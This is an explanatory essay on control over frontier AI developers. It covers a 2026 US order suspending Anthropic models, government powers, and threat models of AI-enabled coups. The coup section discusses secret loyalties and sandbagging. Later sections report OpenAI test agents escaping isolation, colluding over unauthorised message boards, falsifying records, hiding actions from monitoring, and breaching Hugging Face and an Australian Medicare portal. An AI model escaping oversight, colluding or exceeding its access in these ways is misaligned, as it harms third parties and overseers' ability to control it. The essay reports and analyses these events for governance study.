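At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive, a government order that bars giving a technology to foreign persons. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. He warned of criminal and civil penalties, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting every minute, and it stopped getting answers at 9:59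 p.m., less than five hours after the directive arrived (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*).

### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans

The order left American citizens and permanent residents free to use both models. But US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). A French engineer in San Francisco therefore needed a licence, just as a customer in Paris did.

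Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Business accounts were even harder to check. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a company's software may send requests automatically on behalf of staff of any nationality. Anthropic's customers would therefore have had to check their own employees too. With a few months' notice, Anthropic might have built such checks and kept the models available to American users.

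An order like this can cut off a public service's users in an evening, but it does little to restrain insiders. If a faction of American citizens had taken control of Anthropic that week, they could have kept using Mythos 5 inside the company without violating the order.

### Amazon's part

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplies it with compute and sells access to its models. Anthropic gave the clearest statement of Amazon's role on 30 June, when it wrote that the directive came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how an attacker could use one of them.

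Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied this. Its spokesperson told reporters that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and declined to give details. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, credited a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, which the press took to mean Amazon.

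The rest of the account depends on unnamed sources. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the company promptly reported the weakness to Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials during a call on another subject, and they sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials. According to Fortune (2026), it was unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or because the White House asked.

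Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns, S&P Global (2026) reported. The evidence therefore shows that Amazon's researchers found the weakness and that their report reached the government before it acted, but not that Amazon wanted a suspension. The suspension hurt a company Amazon part-owned and took a product off Amazon's own cloud. Amazon's findings still helped close the model everywhere, without Amazon having to switch off any machines.

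The weakness may not have justified the government's response. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, found that less capable models, including some from other developers, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and called the government's reaction "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access itself.

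When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the same department. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both the safeguards Fable 5 had before the suspension and those it had afterwards, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reports their view correctly, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the order.

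### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by the following Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. More than 100 companies and institutions got access, DW reported, and the administration did not reveal how it vetted them. Fable 5, the safer public version, stayed offline. Mythos 5 returned first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government could choose who used it.

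Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic had trained its improved classifier, which also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Requests that the classifier blocks now go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The directive had covered only who could use the models, but officials used it to get Anthropic to change how one of them behaved.

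Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its own engineers working alongside the testers. It promised to report serious weaknesses quickly and to set aside compute for government research. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a common scale for judging how serious a weakness is, so that a minor finding need not lead to another shutdown.

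Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that had represented a customer suing the government. He addressed the letter to Tom Brown, the co-founder in charge of compute, rather than to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the administration had often attacked.

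A developer without working governance might have complied with the suspension but had nobody able to negotiate its end. Switching the models off took one evening, and engineers who feared prosecution might have done it even without a board. Getting them back took 18 days of negotiation, new training and promises about future releases, and only somebody with authority over the company could make those promises.

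### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS confidentially tells one company that it needs a licence. The department does not have to consult the public first, and Kessler said it did not need agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments either. The letter relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these provisions against every foreign person.

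A harder legal question is whether a developer exports anything when its model answers a prompt. The user receives text, while the weights and source code stay on the developer's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

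The government could argue in two ways that remote use of a model counts as an export. First, repeated access may give away much of the model's technology, because a foreign laboratory can put millions of questions to the model and train its own on the replies, a method called distillation. Second, some replies might themselves count as controlled "technology" if they contain information needed to build or use a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that it clearly covered remote use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange with a chatbot as a release of the model's technology.

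I think the doubts are strong for ordinary users but weak for anyone who receives the weights. If the developer's governance broke down, the government would therefore have a much better legal basis for stopping a faction from sending the weights abroad than it had for closing Fable 5.

No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. On 18 June, two House members from each party had written to Lutnick to ask for his evidence, his criteria for restoring access, and whether he had tested other developers' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

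### The objection to sharing Mythos more widely

About six weeks before the suspension, the White House had limited access to an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, without issuing an order. About 50 organisations were using the model, and Anthropic planned to add about 70 more. In late April, officials told Anthropic that they disagreed with the plan.

They had two reasons, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The first was that every new member would be another place from which the model could leak or be misused. A group of unauthorised users had already gained access on the day of the announcement. The second was that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos, and officials feared that more customers would slow it down. Sacks and others believed that Anthropic had less compute than its competitors, according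 to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", in a statement quoted by Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*.

The objection had no evident legal force. The official quoted by Lowenkron and Anderson in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* described a disagreement and cited no order or statute. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the blogger thezvi doubted that the White House had any legal say but thought Anthropic was wise to comply. The company was fighting the Pentagon in court and hoped to win back other agencies, so it had good reason not to risk ignoring the objection.

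Herrera and Nolan reported that the administration soon approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. On 2 June, about five weeks after the objection, Anthropic announced roughly 150 new members, twice as many as it had first proposed.

This agreement caused new trouble when Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 organisations to the approved list, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecoms firm when the government asked. The Post reported that the episode damaged officials' trust. It also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

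If so, Amazon's report gave officials a chance to do what some of them already wanted to do. Gizmodo notes, however, that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the Post, and this version of events makes Amazon's warning less important.

### Other powers and their limits

Governments also have more formal powers than a private objection. The table compares them by the four abilities that make up effective control.

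| Power | Run the model | Stop it | Change it | Admit or exclude users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control directive | No | For foreign users, and in practice for everyone if the developer can't tell them apart | Only by making a change the price of lifting the order | Yes, by exempting a list |
| Informal objection | No | No | No | Only if the developer goes along |
| Defense Production Act | It can require the developer to serve the government | No | Disputed | It can put the government first in the queue |
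| European Commission under the AI Act | No | Within the EU market | It can ask for safer versions and fine a refusal | Within the EU market |
| Nationalisation | Yes, if the staff stay | Yes, except copies beyond its reach | Yes, if the staff stay | Yes, on the developer's own service |

#### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before others. The president can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. Trump used the Act in 2020 to make General Motors give priority to ventilators. In the April dispute over Mythos, the Act might have given the government the priority it wanted without excluding other customers.

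Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened Anthropic with the act in February 2026 but never used it, so no court has ruled on how it applies to a model. The government would have a strong case if it demanded a product that Anthropic already sells, but a weaker one if it demanded that engineers retrain Claude to do things it now refuses. Anthropic could argue that the retrained model is a different product, and that forcing the company to write it violates the company's right to free speech. Congress also has to renew most of the act periodically.

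If a developer's governance breaks down, the act might be more useful against its suppliers than against the developer. A leaderless company may have nobody able to carry out an order, but a cloud provider ordered to keep serving that company would still have managers and engineers. The government would probably have to pay for the machines.

#### The European Commission

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. It can also ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the decision in the EU's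 courts.

The Commission's powers have a clearer legal basis than Lutnick's letter, but the standard companies must meet is vague. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* criticized the act in April for requiring developers to reduce the largest risks without specifying by how much or by what means. The Commission also has no authority over what a developer sells in America. Its powers mostly concern models on the market, so they would do little to stop a faction that kept its best model for private use. A recall could not remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

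#### Taking over the company

A government that nationalises a developer owns it and appoints its managers. In the United States the president probably cannot do this alone. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay the owners fair compensation. Investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion on its first day of trading, so buying out its owners at that price would cost more than the government spends on defence in a year.

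Insolvency would make a takeover much cheaper. In September 2008 the US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, using a law Congress had passed that July. It also took a stake of almost 80 percent in the insurer AIG in return for an emergency loan. A bankrupt developer might accept similar terms, but Congress has passed no equivalent of the 2008 law for AI companies.

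Some researchers expect governments to gain control gradually, through a growing combination of oversight, security rules and contracts that leaves the company in private hands. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke (2024) call this "soft nationalization". Anthropic's June 2026 agreement partly fits that description. It gave the government early access to new models and a say in how they are released, while the company's managers kept their jobs and its shareholders kept the profits.

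Formal ownership would give the state all four abilities only if the engineers stayed, and they could resign, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. The state might also be unable to control copies of the model on foreign servers.

### The case for state power, and the danger of it

The best argument for such powers is that a model can harm people who never chose to use it. Customers can leave a developer they distrust, but a hospital that was never a customer can still be hit by an AI-assisted cyberattack. Just Security observed that when Anthropic held back Mythos in April, no government could have stopped it from releasing the model. The article proposes a power to pause a release when a model crosses a published danger threshold, much as regulators test whether a bank could survive a crisis. Developers could still train and study their models.

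In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Amodei had argued for such a power days earlier, with outside assessment of the risks and protection against political favouritism. A governance failure strengthens the case for this power, because a deadlocked board can't restrain its company and a captured board may not want to.

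The objection is that officials can use the same power arbitrarily or for their own benefit. According to Rozenshtein, the administration reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. An official told Axios that no other model was as dangerous as Mythos, which would justify the different treatment if it was true. OpenAI also came under pressure and limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners whose names it had shared with the government. But it did so in response to a request, whereas Anthropic was under an order backed by criminal penalties.

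Companies find it hard to refuse requests of this kind. Ten days before the directive, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models and ruled out compulsory licensing. Kessler then told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", DW reported.

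Officials could also profit most easily when choosing the customers. Early access to a strong cyber model is worth a great deal to a bank or a security company, and so is a rival's exclusion. No published account shows that anyone sold or traded a place on the Mythos lists, but the administration has not explained how it chose the organisations, so outsiders could not easily detect favouritism. In April the government was itself a customer when it asked to keep other customers out, partly to protect its own service.

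A faction inside a developer could exploit this. It might offer officials early access and a large share of the compute in exchange for quick approval of its own models and long reviews of its competitors'. Each decision could look like ordinary caution about a dangerous technology.

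## Power taken from inside: leaders, small groups and AI agents

The US government needed Anthropic's engineers to switch off Fable 5. A faction that seized a developer would also need engineers, who could refuse or warn the public. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that leaders will stop depending on such people once AI can do their work. The paper is about seizing a whole country, but several of the routes it describes begin inside an AI company.

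### Why coups have needed so many people

In a coup, a small group takes over a state by force or the threat of it. Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions could be enough if the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening, and officers who thought the coup was bound to succeed had little reason to resist. But the plotters still needed soldiers to carry out the coup, and afterwards they needed civil servants to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people could refuse.

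Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. An officer thinking of joining a plot has to consider that his own troops may arrest him.

The argument that AI could replace all these people assumes AI systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and cyberattack, along with robots that can do the work of soldiers and labourers. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that such AI is far beyond what existed in 2025, but note that many researchers and industry leaders think it plausible within five or ten years. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of such a system, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. Robots are further behind and, they concede, still need significant technical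 progress. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production might cut to less than $1.

### Obedience, secret loyalty and exclusive access

An AI workforce might obey whoever is in charge. In one of the report's scenarios, a company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want ethical limits, but managers successfully argue that these would slow the work down. Nobody is planning to seize power when they choose these rules, but the system will then carry out legal orders that a human engineer might have refused.

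Davidson and colleagues expect such choices to be common because leaders have legitimate authority, so obeying them usually looks like correct behaviour. Laws, company rules, instructions and ethics also conflict, and it is hard to specify in advance which should take priority. This is hardest in a constitutional crisis, when the authorities disagree about what is legal. In a war, an army might install obedient systems before anyone had settled the question.

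A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve one person or group. Such a model would work normally for its customers until that person or group needed it. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to train a secret loyalty into a leading model unnoticed, because the work would involve many technical staff. Researchers had already trained models to deceive users about the models' intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover.

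If AI systems did the development work, a chief executive could order them to build in a secret loyalty to him or her without telling any employee. Those systems would help to build the next generation, which could inherit the loyalty, and a government or an army might eventually buy a model that had it. Outside auditors might miss it because their own AI was weaker than the company's, or because the company had not let them see the training data. This is the least certain step in the argument, because the loyalty would have to survive years of testing and retraining by people looking for it, and Davidson and colleagues admit that detection methods will improve too.

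Someone with exclusive access to the strongest AI could be dangerous even if no army or ministry had deployed it. They could use it to break into military systems, plan a political campaign or design weapons. If everyone had equally good AI, they could keep one another in check, but according to the report, access is likely to narrow. Training costs will force some companies out, and governments may merge the remaining projects for security reasons. Inside a company, an executive could demand a version without safeguards or monitoring, arguing that this would save time. Researchers now need access to strong models to do their jobs, but a company that automated research could take that access away.

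Each of these advantages makes the others easier to get. An executive with an obedient workforce could order it to build a secret loyalty into the next model. That model could then do badly in tests on purpose, so that nobody else learned how capable it was.

### When employees can no longer stop a leader by leaving

OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave, which worked because the company was worth little without them. If AI systems did their jobs, training would continue even if every researcher resigned. Even without replacing everyone, a leader with enough AI labour to keep the model running and improving for a few months could outlast a revolt and then hire new people.

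Automation would also reduce what employees know. An engineer who writes the training code can see what it is for and tell a director or a journalist, but an employee who only reads an AI system's summary of the work may have nothing to report.

The same technology could strengthen a board. Directors who dismissed their chief executive would have much less to fear from a revolt if the company's AI systems obeyed whomever the board appointed. But a dismissed chief executive whom the systems still obeyed would keep effective control despite losing formal authority. The outcome would depend on whose orders the systems followed when the board and the chief executive disagreed, and on who controlled the accounts used to access the systems.

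Developers' own figures suggest that employees still have bargaining power but may be losing it quickly. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People set its priorities. According to the news site Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

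Each company measured its own progress by its own definition, so the figures are not comparable, and both companies benefit from looking advanced. Anthropic's 26 percent also does not mean that a quarter of its researchers could leave without harm, since the remaining work may depend on the most experienced of them. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, as saying that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do as they become more powerful.

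### How a company could come to outweigh a state

In a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra argues that a leading AI company could become more powerful than the government that is supposed to regulate it. Just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, she reasons, police and soldiers will need AI at least as good as any that criminals and foreign armies use. This doesn't give any one company much power as long as several sell equally good systems, and Cotra notes that the leading developers have been within a few months of one another.

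Automated research could turn the same few months into a much bigger gap. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and AI then makes research ten times faster at every company. The leader is still four months ahead, but those months now contain as much progress as 40 months did before. Its rivals' systems might be useless against its own, and the state would then have to buy its defenses from the company that most threatened it.

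The company could then sell the government AI systems that obeyed the chief executive over the normal chain of command. Cotra compares this to a government staffed by foreign double agents. Or the company could sell nothing and use its best systems to develop weapons that threatened the army. Both outcomes require a very fast acceleration, which she treats as plausible but not certain.

The events of 2026 point the other way so far. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, but it obeyed the Commerce Department's order within hours, and it could not have resisted an arrest or a court. There were some signs that the government depended on Anthropic, though. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and the National Security Agency reportedly worried that other customers would slow its own use of Mythos. An agency that needs six months to replace a supplier is some way from being controlled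 by it, but could not switch quickly in a crisis.

### What might stop a leader

Competition is the simplest reason to doubt both arguments. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best free models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, a leader who wants to take over a country has little time to do it. Davidson and colleagues reply that the risk would remain serious even if several companies were at the same level, because executives or senior officials could still use their positions to seize power. They also expect the number of leading companies to shrink.

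Published models are an imperfect guide to the gap, because a company may have a better one it has not released. OpenAI said that the July 2026 attack on another company, described below, was driven mainly by a research model it had never meant to release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. The attack shows that outsiders can be affected by a model's capabilities before they have heard of the model, though it does not show that OpenAI was far ahead of its rivals.

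Compute suppliers would have more power over an automated company than over one run by people. Human researchers can work from home if the landlord locks the building, but an AI workforce can't work if the data centre shuts down. A leader who replaced his staff with AI would therefore depend less on employees and more on a supplier such as Amazon or SpaceX. This check could fail because a supplier that sees how much electricity the chips use and whether the customer has paid may not know that part of the work is a plot.

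A government has courts, police and an army, and most of the report's military routes to power require that army to install fully autonomous weapons first. In the exception, a company secretly builds its own forces. It would need factories, materials and many robots, which are hard to hide, so this seems the least likely route unless AI greatly speeds up manufacturing.

Officials also have to want to intervene. Davidson and colleagues list heads of state among the most likely plotters, and a president may prefer to help a company's leader. Nvidia's board reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026 after President Trump pressed it to, according to NBC News coverage listed in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). The board said it had received "input from senior levels of the United States government". Members of both parties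 objected, but Huang stayed. Because Nvidia was a working company whose board could have refused, the case is evidence of a president's influence over who runs a company, but not of what he would do if a company's governance broke down.

A leader might also lose power to the AI that helped him seize it. If his systems were only pretending to share his aims, they could help the coup succeed and then take over. Davidson and colleagues think people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously unreliable. That reluctance gives little protection against a system that hides its aims well, because the leader would see no reason to hesitate. He would also have dismissed the people best able to warn him.

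Cotra adds that the AI systems of two rival armies might cooperate against both governments, even if the systems did not share a goal. Neither she nor Davidson and colleagues can point to a case of this, and today's systems may not show how the ones they describe would behave. But there is now good evidence that a developer can unintentionally lose control of its own agents for days.

### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

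In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. By OpenAI's account, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

Somebody at OpenAI may have noticed earlier that the agents were misbehaving. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote that OpenAI knew of "rogue behavior" and let the tests continue, which he called reckless. The independent assessment he cited found that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, but it did not determine when OpenAI became aware of them, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

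OpenAI determined the cause on its own, then let outsiders check part of its account. Two researchers from METR, which tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. METR took no payment from OpenAI. The researchers found that more than 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to understand how OpenAI was scoring them.

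The visitors mostly examined the week of 7 to 13 July and did not review how OpenAI had run its own investigation. Hawley complained that they could not question the internal model involved in 95 percent of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it. METR also found that the agents had falsified some of their own records in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. Even so, an investigator who has only the developer's logs needs to know whether the agents could alter them.

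### Who decided to stop and to start again

OpenAI itself decided when to pause its training in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI later said it had restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

In September a research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after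 security overhaul* (2026).

The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI had thus designed the tests, judged the results and decided they were good enough.

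The press accounts attribute these decisions to "OpenAI" and do not identify the executive or committee responsible. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee has the right to halt a model's release, but halting a training run is a different decision. Whoever decided, the company had working management that could give up weeks of expensive training. A deadlocked developer might have nobody willing to order a pause, and the people controlling a captured one might see no reason to order it. The engineers could still stop the machines, but they would have to do so on their own responsibility and then resist pressure to restart them.

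### What Congress and the Federal Trade Commission could do

Hawley, who leads a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent Altman a letter on 9 September with 16 questions to answer by 1 October. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models' risks. OpenAI's spokesperson replied to both inquiries by pointing to the company's published report, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). A senator's letter is only a request, and compelling an answer requires a committee subpoena, which takes time and enough votes.

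Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will control those votes from 3 January 2027. Hawley will then lose his chairmanship, and the new majority will decide whether to continue his inquiry. Democrats have many other plans. In the last week of November, most of the statements in Hendrix and Jackson's tracker of promised technology investigations were about Nvidia and its chief executive.

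Congress could also pass laws, but it has done little so far. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. That month, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal and external auditors. AP expects Trump to resist any law that might slow the industry.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has gone further than Congress. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). Two weeks later it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena is more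 than 50 pages long. The agency also plans to question top executives, according to an unnamed source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

The FTC can sue a company over unfair or deceptive practices, and it has done so when companies failed to secure their customers' data. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test and the test leads to a real hack. But the agency may have trouble applying its law to the Hugging Face incident, because Hugging Face is a company that OpenAI's agents attacked, not a consumer whom OpenAI misled. Ferguson also sits on a White House task force that Engadget describes as more interested in American leadership in AI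 than in regulating it. The FTC's latest known step is the October subpoenas.

These powers can uncover past mistakes and perhaps punish them. They could not have ended the July attack, because only OpenAI could see and stop its agents. An order like the one that closed Fable 5 would not have stopped the agents either, because they were already working inside the company that built them.

### The Medicare portal

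Outsiders may have to wait a long time for the facts, as Australia did. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the government called the effects minor.

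In November a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. The table follows the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, except for the last date, which comes from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
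| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

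OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach for most of this time. It discovered what its agent had done only when it reviewed billions of old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. It then waited about four weeks before writing to the agency, and sent the message to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and conceded that this "was not good enough".

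The government was slow too. Its systems had not detected the break-in, and the news took nine days to get from the inbox to the prime minister's office. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Officials also worried that OpenAI would publish the news before they did. The agency's security chief said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the agency's consent.

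The known extent of the problem grew as OpenAI disclosed more. In September ministers said that an agent's contact with three other government websites appeared to be "entirely normal" and had involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five federal and state government websites. Both statements may be true, since the company did not claim that every site had lost private data. But the government could not have corrected its own figure without the company's help.

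OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on the wider search, which used about 7,000 chips to process some 50 million gigabytes of data. By October it had warned more than 100 organisations around the world. Only OpenAI had both the records and the computers to do this. If it had been bankrupt, a court-appointed trustee might have struggled to justify the expense to creditors, and those organisations might not have been warned. A leader who wanted to hide what his agents were doing could have cancelled the search even more easily.

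Australian law left companies to decide whether to disclose such incidents (Computertrends, *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*). On 10 November the government announced plans for a dedicated AI regulator with "significant penalties", and it intends to introduce legislation in 2027, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Developers would have to report breaches by their models immediately, and the regulator could test models itself. Police had not opened an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of another outlet's story.

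OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome a duty to report. In this case, Australia would have learned of the breach up to 29 days sooner under such a duty, which is the time between when OpenAI recorded it and when it sent its email. The duty would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because OpenAI had not yet found the breach.

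## How a contest for control would run

In most disputes from 2023 to 2026, one party put pressure on a developer that could still respond. If a developer's governance failed, several parties would act at once, and most would need help from the others. The table compares what each can do, how fast, and with what drawbacks.

| Party | Run the model | Stop it | Change it | Admit or exclude users | How fast | What acting may cost it |
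|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board and chief executive | Through the staff | Through the staff | Through the staff | Through the staff | Hours | A revolt, if the staff reject the order |
| Engineers and researchers | Yes | Yes, except copies that others host | Yes | Yes, on the developer's own service | Minutes to stop it, months to improve it | Pay, shares and possibly prosecution |
| Compute supplier | No | Yes, on its own machines | No | No | Minutes in practice, often months under the contract | Rent, damages and other tenants' trust |
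| Cloud provider with a hosted copy | Its own copy | Its own copy | Mostly the filters around it | Its own customers | Minutes | Future models, or a lawsuit |
| Large customer | No | No | No | It can only leave | An afternoon to several weeks | Rebuilding its product on another model |
| Government | If it has a copy, or the staff obey | By ordering others to | By making a change the price of approval | By exempting a list | Hours for an order, months or years for a law | Lawsuits, and perhaps its own use of the model |
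| Court or bankruptcy trustee | Through the staff | By order | Through the staff | By order | Days for an urgent order, a month or more for a sale | Delay, while the assets lose value |

Only the staff have all four abilities, and even they can't reach copies that other companies host. Most of the other parties are better at stopping a model than at running one. Stopping a model takes minutes, but running it for months takes a lot of money, and improving it also takes a research team. Someone who wants to stop the model therefore has the best chance in the first few hours, and after that the advantage passes to whoever can pay for chips and people.

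### Measuring each party's power

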